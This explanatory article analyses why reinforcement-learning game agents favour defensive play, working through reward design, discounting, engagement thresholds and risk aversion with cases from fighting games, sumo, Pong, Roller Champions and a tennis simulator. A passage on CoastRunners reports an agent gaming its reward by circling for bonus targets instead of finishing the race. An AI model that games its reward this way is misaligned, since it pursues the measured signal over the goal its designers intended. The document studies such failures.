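# Why reinforcement-learning agents learn defensive play instead of attack: rewards, exploration and opponents

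## How competitive agents are trained, and what counts as defensive play

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used it to build strong players of backgammon, chess, Go and many video games, and more recently to teach humanoid robots to box. The programmer supplies the rules and the reward, and the agent learns most of its tactics during training.

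Trained agents sometimes use surprisingly cautious tactics. An agent trained to win fights may back away from its opponent for a whole match, and a tennis agent may prolong rallies it could try to finish. Some of this is bad play, but some is very good play that only looks bad, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### A duel with two actions

A small invented game illustrates most of the terms. Two fighters face each other for at most ten steps, and the first hit wins the match. At each step the agent either attacks or waits. An attack hits the opponent 30% of the time, leads to a counter that hits the agent 20% of the time, and otherwise has no effect. Waiting only uses up a step. For now, the opponent is a fixed program that counters attacks but never starts one. The agent's reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 if time runs out.

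The state is the information that describes the situation at a given step. Here the number of steps left is enough, but real games require far more. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained to duel in the commercial game Blade & Soul. Their state includes both fighters' health, the distance between them, the time remaining and the recovery times of 44 skills, and the agent has roughly 144 possible actions every tenth of a second.

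A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. "Always wait" is a policy, and so is "attack with probability 0.7 while more than three steps remain". In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters.

An episode is one match from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. Discounting also gives a losing agent a reason to stall. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 for losing counts as −0.81 from two steps away but only −0.39 from nine.

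The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. With one step left in the duel, attacking is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and waiting is worth 0. With two steps left and γ = 0.9, attacking is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.145, because the agent can try again if nothing happens. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, since the agent can still attack at the last step. Attacking is worth more than waiting in both cases and at every earlier step. An agent that always attacks wins about 60% of its matches and loses about 40%.

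The agent is not given any of these percentages at the start. Some methods estimate the values and correct the estimates during play. After each step, they move the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the next state. Other methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected. With both kinds of method, the agent gets evidence about attacking mainly from the attacks it tries.

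### Exploration and self-play

Because of that dependence, a single loss can stop an agent from attacking. Suppose that at the last step of the duel both estimates start at zero and each correction covers a tenth of the gap. If the first attack to settle a match loses it, as two in five do, the estimate for attack drops to −0.1 while the estimate for waiting stays at 0. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate will then never attack at that step again, even though attacking is actually worth +0.1.

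The remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes actions that currently look worse in order to learn about them. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a small probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent still chooses the worse-looking one 5% of the time, which would eventually correct the mistake in this duel. ε-greedy helps much less when a useful attack takes a long run of coordinated movements. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) judged that boxing humanoids could not learn stably by fighting each other from scratch, because they lacked basic tactical competence, and added a warm-up stage in which the robots first learn to strike.

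Most competitive agents train by self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. Cohen explains in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents* (2020) that the opponent is effectively part of the agent's environment, since its moves help determine the next state and the reward. A copy is a convenient opponent because it is about as strong as the learner and improves along with it.

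The drawback of self-play is that the environment keeps changing. The 30% success rate in the duel applies to only one particular opponent. If the copy learns to parry and the rate falls to 15%, an attack at the last step is worth −0.05 and the agent should wait. But the copy learns to parry only if the agent attacks it. Murphy notes that self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) if both players see everything. At an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its policy alone. In other games, self-play may cycle and produce policies that a new opponent can easily exploit, which is one reason trainers often draw opponents from a pool of saved policies.

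### Rewards at the end and rewards at every step

The duel gives a reward only when the match ends. This sparse reward matches the goal, but a beginner may never receive a positive one. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, where they trained simulated sumo wrestlers. The winner gets +1,000 and the loser −1,000, but a humanoid that moves at random can hardly stand, let alone push an opponent out of the ring. So they began with a dense reward, given at every step, for staying upright and near the centre. They then faded it out in favour of the win/loss reward, typically after 10–15% of training.

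Adding rewards to the win/loss signal in this way is called reward shaping. When Bansal and colleagues kept the dense reward throughout training instead of fading it out, the wrestlers learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, but agents trained with the fading reward beat them comfortably. Murphy illustrates the same hazard with a hypothetical soccer player that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly. One mathematically restricted form, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

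Many systems combine a reward for the final result with rewards during play. The Blade & Soul agents get +10 for a win and −10 for a loss. At every step, they also get a reward based on the change in their health relative to the opponent's, scaled to be comparable in size to the reward for the result.

How much a designer needs the extra rewards depends partly on how long the agent can train. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached superhuman play of a strategy game on the win/loss reward alone, with self-play games that averaged about 730 turns. In a smaller comparison, shaping sped up learning, but the lead of runs with shaping over runs without it shrank from 150 points of Elo (a rating of relative playing strength) after 24 hours to 90 after 48.

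### Four terms and three cases

Engagement is an action that risks a loss for a chance of a decisive gain. Attack is the only such action in the duel. Defensive play is behaviour that lowers the chance of losing soon but also lowers the chance of winning soon. The term doesn't imply that the play is good or bad. Passivity is defensive play that does worse at the intended goal than a more active policy the agent could have followed. Reward collecting is gathering intermediate rewards instead of pursuing the goal they were meant to support.

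Whether an agent is passive therefore depends on how its average reward compares with what it could earn by attacking. The duelling agent that always waits is passive under the rules of its game. It never loses a match, but it averages a reward of 0 per match before discounting, while the agent that always attacks averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

In the penalty shootout that Bansal and colleagues built, the goalkeeper gets +1,000 for a successful defence and −1,000 for leaving an area that reaches three units from the goal. A keeper who stays in this area gives up no chance of winning, because the keeper wins by stopping the ball. Staying there therefore hardly counts as defensive play in the sense above, and certainly not as passivity. Cohen's soccer agents are a better test because any of them may score. After Unity, the company behind the software, removed the fixed positions of goalie and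 striker, players still learned to drop back while a teammate went forward. A player who drops back gives up chances to score, but this is good defensive play if the team wins more as a result.

One keeper in the shootout kept its dense reward throughout training. It stayed in goal and learned to stay on its feet, but it didn't learn to defend, so its behavior counts as reward collecting rather than defensive play.

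Whether running away until time expires counts as passive play depends on the score and on how the game treats a timeout. In the humanoid boxing game of *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), strikes reduce the opponent's hit points, and the player with more hit points at timeout wins. Running is therefore a way to win for a boxer who is ahead. A boxer who runs while behind is clearly being passive, because it accepts a certain defeat when attacking might avoid one. In the sumo game, both wrestlers lose 1,000 points for a draw, the same penalty as for a loss, so neither gains by running out the clock. Video of the footwork alone can't show which of these cases applies.

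The racer that circles for bonuses comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent turns in a lagoon and knocks over the same three targets each time they reappear. It outscores human players by 20% on average without finishing the course. It is collecting reward rather than playing defensively, and it isn't cautious, since it crashes into other boats and repeatedly catches fire. A designer who called it passive would look for the wrong fix.

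### What the usual measures miss

Researchers usually judge how defensive an agent is by measuring how often it attacks, how far it stays from the opponent, how long its games last, how many end because time runs out, or how many it wins. Each of these measures is useful but can be misleading.

Attack rate can make agents look aggressive even when they rarely attack a nearby opponent. In one variant of the game in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), agents use the attack action constantly while nobody is in range and almost stop when an opponent comes close. Distance from the opponent can make an aggressive agent look defensive, because some fighters do their damage from afar. *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compares a fighting-game agent trained on a defensive reward with one trained on the default reward.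 The defensive agent keeps noticeably further away and fires projectiles slightly more often.

Long games and frequent timeouts don't necessarily indicate defensive play, because matches can also end slowly when both players are good. For example, the superhuman Generals.io agent plays long games against itself. Timeouts are also weak evidence unless we know who wins when time runs out, as the boxing rule shows.

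Win rate is a limited measure of a playing style because it depends on the opponents. In a symmetric game, an agent facing an exact copy of itself wins as often as it loses, whether the two attack or circle each other. Against weak opponents, nearly any competent style wins. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, reports an agent that favours long rallies and avoiding errors, and wins 98.2–100% of its matches against simulated opponents of middling skill. A more active policy could hardly do better against those opponents, but the result doesn't show what would happen against stronger ones.

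The Blade & Soul agents show that longer games don't always mean weaker play. Oh and colleagues trained an aggressive, a balanced and a defensive version, and used game length as a proxy for defensiveness. The aggressive agent's games averaged 66.6 seconds and the defensive agent's 179.9, just under the 180-second limit. The defensive agent won 63.2% of 1,000 games against a baseline agent, slightly more than the aggressive agent's 59.5%. Against professional players, however, the defensive agent went 5–5 and the aggressive one 11–1.

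So the defensive style was no handicap against one kind of opponent but apparently a serious one against another. The second finding rests on 22 games, and the professionals suggested it was partly due to something that has little to do with tactics, since people need breaks between exchanges and the aggressive agent allowed them none. Still, this is the right sort of evidence, because separating skilled defence from passivity requires testing a more active policy under the same rules and against the same opponents to see which does better.

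### Four possible causes

An agent that avoids its opponent may do so for any of four reasons.

1. Defence wins the real game. Under the actual rules and against the opponents the agent will actually meet, avoiding the fight produces better results than seeking it, as it does for the boxer who is ahead on hit points.

2. The reward pays for caution. The designer's reward departs from the goal in a way that favours safe play. If a loss in the duel cost 2 instead of 1, an attack at the last step would be worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the agent should wait, although its odds in the fight are the same as before.

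3. Learning never finds attack. Attacking well would earn more even under the reward as written, but early attempts are clumsy or unlucky, and the agent gives them up before it becomes good at them.

4. Both sides settle on not fighting. Each agent's best reply to the other is to hold back, so neither gains by changing alone. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, agents in some variants learn to avoid hurting each other, and kills almost vanish by the last stages of training.

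These causes can work together. If two agents in self-play each get a small reward for every step they survive, waiting becomes more attractive to both. Once both wait, neither gets much practice at attacking, so they may have no attack worth using even after the reward is corrected.

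## When declining to fight earns more reward

An agent that maximises expected reward will decline a fight whenever declining has a higher expected reward than fighting. Which is higher depends on the agent's chance of winning and on three rewards that the designer chooses: w for a win, l for a loss and d for no decision.

### The engagement threshold

Suppose a fight settles the match at once. The agent wins with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, so fighting has an expected reward of pw + (1 − p)l. Declining brings d for certain. Fighting is better when

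pw + (1 − p)l > d.

Subtracting l from both sides and dividing by w − l, which is positive because a win pays more than a loss, gives

p > (d − l)/(w − l).

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold, the chance of winning above which a fight is worth starting. Four ways of scoring a match illustrate how much this threshold can vary.

| Win | Loss | No decision | Fight only if the chance of winning is above |
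|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| +1 | −5 | 0 | 5/6 |
| +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, a draw carries the same penalty as a loss, so the agent should fight if it has any chance of winning. Bansal and colleagues scored their sumo matches this way.

The formula also applies to the duel with two actions, where half of the attacks have no effect. At the last step, an attack without effect has the same result as waiting, so only the attacks that settle the match affect which action is better. The agent wins 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60% of those. That is above the threshold of 1/2 for a loss of −1 but below the threshold of 2/3 for a loss of −2, so the heavier penalty made waiting the better choice.

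Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on where d lies between l and w. Adding 2 to each reward in the second row of the table and then dividing by 3 gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and +2/3 for a draw. A designer who sets the loss at −5 to make an agent careful has in effect chosen these rewards, though few designers would knowingly give a draw two thirds of the reward for a win. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that loses marks for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer.

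### When a larger penalty changes nothing

Now suppose that every match must end in a win or a loss, that the only reward comes at the end, and that there is no discounting. A policy that wins a fraction P of its matches has an expected return of

Pw + (1 − P)l = l + (w − l)P.

The average reward per match rises with the win probability P as long as a win earns more reward than a loss, so the policy that wins most often is the best one under every such reward. With a win at +1 and a loss at −1, a policy that wins 60% of its matches averages +0.2 and one that wins 40% averages −0.2. With the loss at −5, the averages fall to −1.4 and −2.6. The order stays the same because every match ends in a win or a loss, so a cautious agent has no third outcome to choose.

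An agent may still retreat a lot in such a game if retreating wins more matches, but the size of the loss penalty can't make retreating the best policy. It might still affect training, since larger rewards can cause larger and less stable changes to the network, which could leave the agent with a worse policy.

### Draws, clocks and discounting

Most real training set-ups break at least one of those conditions.

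In the simplest case, waiting leads to a draw. If losing the duel gives a reward of −L, always attacking averages about 0.6 − 0.4L and always waiting averages 0. Attacking is better as long as L is below 1.5. Above that, the best policy is never to attack, even though the fight itself is the same.

Many draws exist only because of a time limit, so the timeout rule sets d. If the rule gives the win to the boxer with more hit points, d equals w and the threshold is 1 for a boxer who is ahead and can run safely until time expires, while d equals l and the threshold is 0 for the boxer who is behind.

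Discounting breaks the argument even when there are no draws, because it penalizes a later loss less than an early one. Suppose an agent can fight now, with probability p of winning, or stall and lose for certain in T steps. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, fighting is worth 2p − 1 and stalling is worth −γ^T, so the agent should fight only if p > (1 − γ^T)/2. Without discounting the threshold is 0, as it should be when the alternative is certain defeat. With γ = 0.9 and T = 10 it is about 33%. An agent with a 30% chance of winning will then prefer to stall, which is passive play because it gives up that chance only to delay a loss.

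A heavier penalty for losing raises the threshold. If a loss gives a reward of −5, stalling is worth −5γ^T and the threshold becomes 5(1 − γ^T)/6, or about 54% in the same example. Although every match still ends in a win or a loss, the penalty now changes the best policy because the agent can delay the loss. The effect is much weaker when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of delay, and rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the threshold is about 5%.

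### Rewards and costs during play

A reward for each step survived has a similar effect. Suppose the agent gets 0.01 per step, a win and a loss are worth +1 and −1, and one chance to fight comes with 50 steps left. Declining earns 0.5 by the end, so the threshold is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 75%. With 100 steps left, the threshold is 100%, and no fight is worth starting. If the chance to fight comes again at every step, the agent does best by waiting until the very end to fight. A penalty of 0.01 per step instead lowers the threshold to 25% with 50 steps left.

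Penalties for contact can also discourage engagement even when avoidance isn't the best policy. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a simulated robot that has to press a button, with a collision penalty that the experimenters deliberately set far too high. Policies trained with an existing method, Domino, never touched the button and ended with returns near zero. But policies that began from a better starting point, found in a separate search phase, all pressed the button and earned much more under the same penalty. Pressing was still the better policy, but Domino had failed to find it. A designer who saw only Domino's results might wrongly conclude that the penalty had made avoidance optimal.

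Survival can matter to an agent even when the designer gives no reward for it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that have a budget. Each reward adds to the budget or subtracts from it, and the episode ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent only maximises expected total reward, but it has a reason to be careful, because running out means losing everything it could have earned later. It also has a reason to be reckless, because it can't lose more than it has left.

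Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A vague reply always brings +1. A moderate reply brings +10 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest, an average of 7. A very detailed reply brings +10 in 95% of cases and −100 in the rest, an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one reply to go, the assistant can lose only the 10 it has, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9. It therefore picks the detailed reply, even though that reply has the worst possible outcome. With the same budget but a long conversation ahead, the vague reply can be the best choice until the assistant has built up enough satisfaction to survive a bad outcome.

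Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved versions of this for the general model. An agent with a large budget picks whatever has the highest average reward. An agent with a small budget tends to favour survival when much time remains and to gamble when little does. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't stop the gambling, since the agent is already losing all it can. The proofs concern ideal agents with a single resource and known probabilities, so they show which behaviour the reward favours, not what a trained network will do. A fighter low on health is in a similar position if it earns rewards throughout the match. It has good reason to keep away early on and much less in the last seconds.

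### Cautious payoffs and risk-averse objectives

All the agents above are risk-neutral: they care only about the average return, so they are cautious when caution earns a higher average return. A risk-averse agent's objective depends on the spread of possible returns or on the worst of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second averages 5.5, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it, though a designer might well want the first.

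One popular risk-averse objective is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to the costs of unsafe behaviour, but it also works for match results. Suppose a win earns +1, a loss −1 and declining to fight 0, and the agent wins 80% of its fights. Fighting earns +0.6 on average, so a risk-neutral agent fights. The worst fifth of outcomes are all losses, so an agent that considers only those values the fight at −1 and declines. Under CVaR, the agent fights only if its probability of winning is above 1 − α/2. This threshold is 1/2 when α is 1, which is the risk-neutral case, and rises to 3/4 for the worst half of outcomes and 9/10 for the worst fifth.

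A risk-neutral agent that receives −9 for a loss also has a threshold of 9/10, so we can't tell from a single fight which kind of agent is playing. More generally, *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the simplest approach to risk aversion as a non-linear transformation of each reward. In a match with a reward only at the end, this is the same as choosing new values for w, l and d.

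The two kinds of agent can behave differently when rewards accumulate during play. Skalse and Abate proved that a designer cannot always rewrite a reward function to make an ordinary agent risk-averse about the original return. If two reward functions rank every possible history in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so both lead to the same choices between gambles. Intuitively, a risk-averse agent's willingness to gamble may depend on how much it has already earned, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate allow for exceptions when only some histories can occur, and a match with a single reward at the end is close to one of these exceptions.

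The rescaling argument doesn't apply to CVaR, even in matches without draws, because an agent judged on its worst fifth of matches scores −1 whether it loses 30% or 90% of all its matches. A beginner that improves from 90% losses to 50% therefore gets the same score as before. This can leave training stuck on poor policies, and is one reason risk-averse training may produce agents that are timid without being safe.

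Designers often subtract a penalty for failure from the reward instead, which can make the agent more cautious than the task requires. *Vulcan* (2018) gives a small example with three actions and a limit on the acceptable probability of failure. The first action is safer than it needs to be, the second earns the most within the limit, and the third is too risky. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of M times the probability of failure, the third action scores highest for every M below 125 and the first for every M above it. No value of M makes the agent choose the second.

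*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in robot-navigation experiments. A robot gathers payloads on a grid and has to bring them to a transmission point. On a 7 × 7 grid with three obstacles, a policy trained on a proper risk measure avoided carrying large payloads a long way. It earned about 10% more on average than the risk-neutral policy, and its semideviation, a one-sided measure of spread, was 4.5% lower. No policy can beat an optimal risk-neutral policy on average reward, so the risk-neutral training must have stopped short of the optimum. A policy that used a single hand-tuned threshold for caution lost almost half of the average reward and also had a larger spread, so its caution did not make it safer.

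Risk aversion doesn't always lead to defensive play. Suppose a win returns +1, a loss returns −1, and the objective is the average return minus its variance. An agent choosing between a certain loss and a fight it would win 30% of the time will choose the certain loss, which scores −1. The fight has an average return of −0.4 and a variance of 0.84, so it scores −1.24.

### Roller Champions: how much the other side's goals cost

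In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) varied a penalty of this kind in a commercial game. Two teams of three skate around an oval arena. To open the goal, a team must carry the ball past a series of checkpoints in order. It can then shoot, or keep the ball for more laps to make the goal worth more points. A team that loses the ball can also lose all its laps and checkpoints.

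The agents got a reward of 2 for each point scored and a small reward for each checkpoint. Teammates shared all rewards. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty equal to that reward times a multiplier. The experimenters compared three settings.

- With a multiplier of 1, which makes the game zero-sum, the agents were cautious and defensive, and never tried for goals worth several points.
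- With a multiplier of one half, they often tried for such goals and also developed sophisticated defence.
- With no penalty, they learned to score multi-point goals very quickly but took longer to defend well.

Each training episode ended with the first goal, so one team always scored and the other always conceded. The multiplier mattered because goals differed in value. A team with an open goal could take a small goal now rather than risk conceding while trying for a larger one later. If all goals had been worth the same, the rescaling argument would have applied, apart from discounting and the small checkpoint rewards, and the multiplier would hardly have mattered.

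In a simplified version, suppose a shot now is sure to score one point, another lap would raise the goal to three points, and a team that loses the ball on that lap always concedes one point. If the penalty for conceding is multiplied by m, scoring after the lap is worth 3, shooting now is worth 1 and losing the ball is worth −m, in units of the reward for one point. By the formula for the engagement threshold, the extra lap is worthwhile if the chance of completing it and scoring is above (1 + m)/(3 + m). This threshold is 33% with no penalty, 43% with half the penalty and 50% with the full penalty.

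The shift is in the direction that Iskander and colleagues observed, but their agents never tried for larger goals at the full penalty, which suggests that more was at stake in the real game. For example, a team that loses the ball may concede more than one point. The result also doesn't establish that the zero-sum agents were passive. The experimenters compared how many points the versions scored and watched them play, but published no matches between them. Taking the certain point may have been the stronger strategy, though it was probably less fun to play against, and Ubisoft cared about that at least as much as about winning.

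In an earlier version of the system, before the developers blocked actions that were unavailable at a given moment, training with penalties was unstable and ended with agents that did nothing. Iskander and colleagues attributed such problems to what they called superstition, in which an agent credits its own actions with rewards and penalties that other players caused. But without the penalty, a team has no reason to stop its opponents from scoring, and the developers found self-play useful for preventing the two sides from collaborating.

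### Pong: when agents stop serving

An older experiment varied the reward for winning a point instead of the penalty for losing one. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained pairs of agents to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to keep a ball from getting past. Each agent used its own neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen images. An agent that missed the ball always received −1. The reward for getting the ball past the opponent, ρ, ranged from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, so that at the lowest setting both players received −1 whenever either missed.

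After each point, the player who scored must press a button to relaunch the ball. This is a clean test of willingness to engage, because a player who never presses it can't concede another point. If that player wins the next point with probability p, relaunching is worth pρ − (1 − p) and not relaunching is worth 0. The player should therefore relaunch only if p > 1/(1 + ρ). The table lists this threshold and the average delay that Tampuu and colleagues measured over ten test games at each setting.

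| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Chance of scoring needed to justify a serve | Average delay before serving, in frames |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 50% | 114 |
| +0.75 | 57% | 129 |
| +0.5 | 67% | 148 |
| +0.25 | 80% | 276 |
| 0 | no chance is enough | 408 |
| −0.25 | no chance is enough | 449 |
| −0.5 | no chance is enough | 433 |
| −0.75 | no chance is enough | 592 |
| −1 | no chance is enough | 393 |

The agents took a small share of their actions at random, and random presses alone would relaunch the ball after a little more than 400 frames. The delay was roughly that long when ρ was 0 and at every value below it, so the agents had stopped choosing to serve.

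The formula gets the end point right, but it predicts that the agents should have stopped serving sooner. Two equally good players each win about half the points, so unless serving is a large advantage, a serve at ρ = 0.75 is already worth about 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125. Yet the agents went on serving at 0.75, 0.5 and even 0.25, though more and more slowly. They were probably too optimistic. In ordinary Pong they expected a return of about +0.5 in most situations, when two equal players should expect about 0. Tampuu and colleagues suspected that more accurate estimates would have led the agents to cooperate at higher values of ρ. A trained agent's threshold depends on its estimates of its chances, which can be too high or too low.

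Refusing to serve and playing safe rallies were separate behaviours. At ρ = 0 the players averaged only 4.3 hits per point, fewer than the 7.2 of ordinary Pong. Very long rallies appeared only at −0.75 and −1, where the players averaged about 410 and 655 hits, with enormous variation. At ρ = 0 an agent loses nothing when its opponent misses, so it has no reason to send back an easy ball. At −1 it is penalised as much for its opponent's miss as for its own, so the best the two can do is keep the ball in play. In some rallies both agents moved to the upper edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth.

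### The same agent can avoid one fight and start another

The threshold applies to each fight separately, so a single policy can produce both retreat and attack. An agent that receives +1 for a win, −5 for a loss and 0 for a draw has a threshold of 5/6. Against a fresh opponent, it might have a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the agent keeps away. If the opponent stumbles or runs low on health and the chance rises to 90%, fighting is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the agent attacks. Someone who watched only part of the match could therefore mistake the agent for a consistently timid or ruthless one.

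Waiting for a better moment can also be right when the payoffs are balanced. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the agent has a 60% chance of winning if it fights now. At the next step, its chance will be either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. Fighting now is worth +0.2. If the agent waits, it can fight at 90% for +0.8 and decline at 30% for 0, an average of +0.4. It should therefore decline the 60% fight, even though the formula with d = 0 gives a threshold of 50%. Here d should be the value of everything the agent can still do after declining, rather than the value of a draw. That value is 0.4, which raises the threshold to 70%.

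An attack rate averaged over a whole match doesn't show how the decision to attack depends on the agent's chance of winning. A researcher can estimate that chance by starting fights from saved positions, then see how high it is when the agent begins to attack. If attacks begin near the threshold that the payoffs imply, with the value of waiting included, the reward is enough to explain the caution. If an agent with a threshold of 5/6 still holds back when its chance of winning is 95%, with no better opportunity to wait for, the penalty for losing can't be the whole explanation.

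## A worked case: the tennis agent that lobs

Mohan trained a tennis agent that wins nearly all its matches by keeping the ball in play. Mohan calls this a defensive bias and a fundamental limitation of the work. The agent makes a good test case because Mohan also published the chance that each stroke wins or loses the point. These probabilities are enough to calculate which strokes win the most points and which earn the most reward, and so how much of the agent's caution needs further explanation.

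### The simulator and the agent

At each step in the simulator, the agent picks a stroke, and a random draw decides whether the agent wins the point, loses it or plays on. The opponent is represented only in the probabilities of those outcomes. The simulator doesn't model the ball and models almost nothing of the court, but it keeps a full tennis score, with games, sets and tiebreaks. The agent has ten actions and can use only those that fit the situation.

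| Action | Wins at once | Loses at once | Play continues | Wins the point in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat serve, wide | 42% | 13% | 45% | 67.3% |
| Flat serve, down the middle | 40% | 12% | 48% | 67.0% |
| Kick serve at the body | 28% | 8% | 64% | 64.0% |
| Aggressive return | 20% | 18% | 62% | 54.9% |
| Neutral return | 14% | 10% | 76% | 56.8% |
| Blocked return | 9% | 6% | 85% | 56.8% |
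| Aggressive groundstroke | 16% | 15% | 69% | 51.6% |
| Neutral groundstroke | 9% | 7% | 84% | 56.3% |
| Approach to the net | 14% | 13% | 73% | 51.9% |
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 89% | 54.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other three, which are Mohan's. For a rally stroke, it gives the chance of winning the point by repeating that stroke until the point ends. As in the duel, only the strokes that decide the point matter, so an agent that always lobs wins 6/(6 + 5) = 54.5% of its rallies. For a serve or return, it gives the chance of winning the point if the agent plays neutral groundstrokes afterwards. A blocked return, for example, wins 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.5625 = 56.8% of points.

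These sums leave out the simulator's modifiers, which scale the chance of winning. A stroke loses 2% of that chance after eight shots and 5% after fifteen, and another 5% when both players have at least three points in the game. Fatigue has little effect because only the difference between the players counts, and they tire at much the same rate. An opponent skill of 0.50 changes nothing, and a skill of 0.55, which Mohan labels challenging, lowers the chance by 2.5%. The modifiers don't make attacking strokes better than lobs. Even if the 5% cut for long rallies applied to every lob and to no other stroke, lobbing would still win 53.3% of rallies.

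The agent receives +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing it and +0.05 whenever play continues. Winning with an aggressive stroke adds 0.4, as does winning a rally of more than six shots. The agent also receives bonuses for important points, for breaking the opponent's serve and for holding its own. Losing with an aggressive stroke gives −0.8 instead of −1. The discount factor is 0.99.

Over 1,500 training matches, Mohan raised the opponent's skill from 0.40 to 0.50 in four stages. The finished agent won 98.2% of 500 matches at skill 0.50. It blocked about 94% of returns, and 60–63% of its rally strokes were lobs. But it also took risks, as 88–92% of its serves were flat and wide, the serve most likely to lose the point at once, and 29–32% of its rally strokes were aggressive.

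### Which strokes win points

Blocking is a sound way to return serve, according to the table. It wins 56.8% of points, against 54.9% for an aggressive return, and leads the neutral return by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The wide flat serve is also the best of its group. Mohan suggests at one point that the agent prefers this serve because it keeps the point going and reduces early errors, but the table shows that it is a risky serve that is worth the risk.

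In rallies, the neutral groundstroke wins most often, followed by the lob and then the two attacking strokes. The agent uses the neutral stroke only 6–8% of the time. Its lobs are therefore mildly passive, but a simple calculation suggests that attacking too much loses it more rallies. If the agent mixed its strokes in the reported proportions regardless of the situation, it would win about 53% of rallies. Replacing all the lobs with neutral strokes would raise this to 54%, while replacing the aggressive strokes would raise it to 55%.

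None of these differences is large enough to show up clearly in match results, because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match*, derive the chance of winning a game from the chance of winning a point, assuming that points are independent. At skill 0.50, Mohan's agent wins 65.0% of points on its own serve and 52.6% on the opponent's. By their formula, it should win about 83% of its service games and 56% of its return games. It should then win about 94% of sets and 99% of best-of-three matches, close to the 98.2% that Mohan measured. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, estimates the same effect on a smaller scale for professionals. Winning 0.4 percentage points more of the points on serve would raise a player's chance of winning the match by 2.4 percentage points.

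The match record is also weak evidence of the agent's skill. According to the table, an agent that picked at random among the available strokes would win about 64% of points on serve and 54% on return, and therefore about 99% of its matches too. Mohan discarded the first version of the simulator partly because a random policy won 65% of its serve points, but the published table gives almost the same figure. The random agent wins so often because every stroke in the table is more likely to win the point than to lose it. The average shot in real tennis has no such advantage. *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis* (Chan, Fearing and colleagues, 2021) puts it at 13.0% winners and 13.4% errors, using a model fitted to shots from the Australian Open.

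Near-perfect records against a fixed opponent are not unusual. In *ShuttleEnv* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a badminton agent trained only on who won each rally beat a fixed opponent in 98.3% of 1,000 matches.

Mohan judges the agent's style partly by comparison with professional men, who block an estimated 20–30% of returns and lob on 5–15% of rally strokes. The comparison shows that the agent doesn't play like a person, but human habits don't reliably show the best strategy even in real tennis. Chan and colleagues' model suggests that a professional with average accuracy would win more by aiming more shots at the middle of the court. Dupuy finds that most of 151 professionals make the opposite error and serve more cautiously than would win them the most points.

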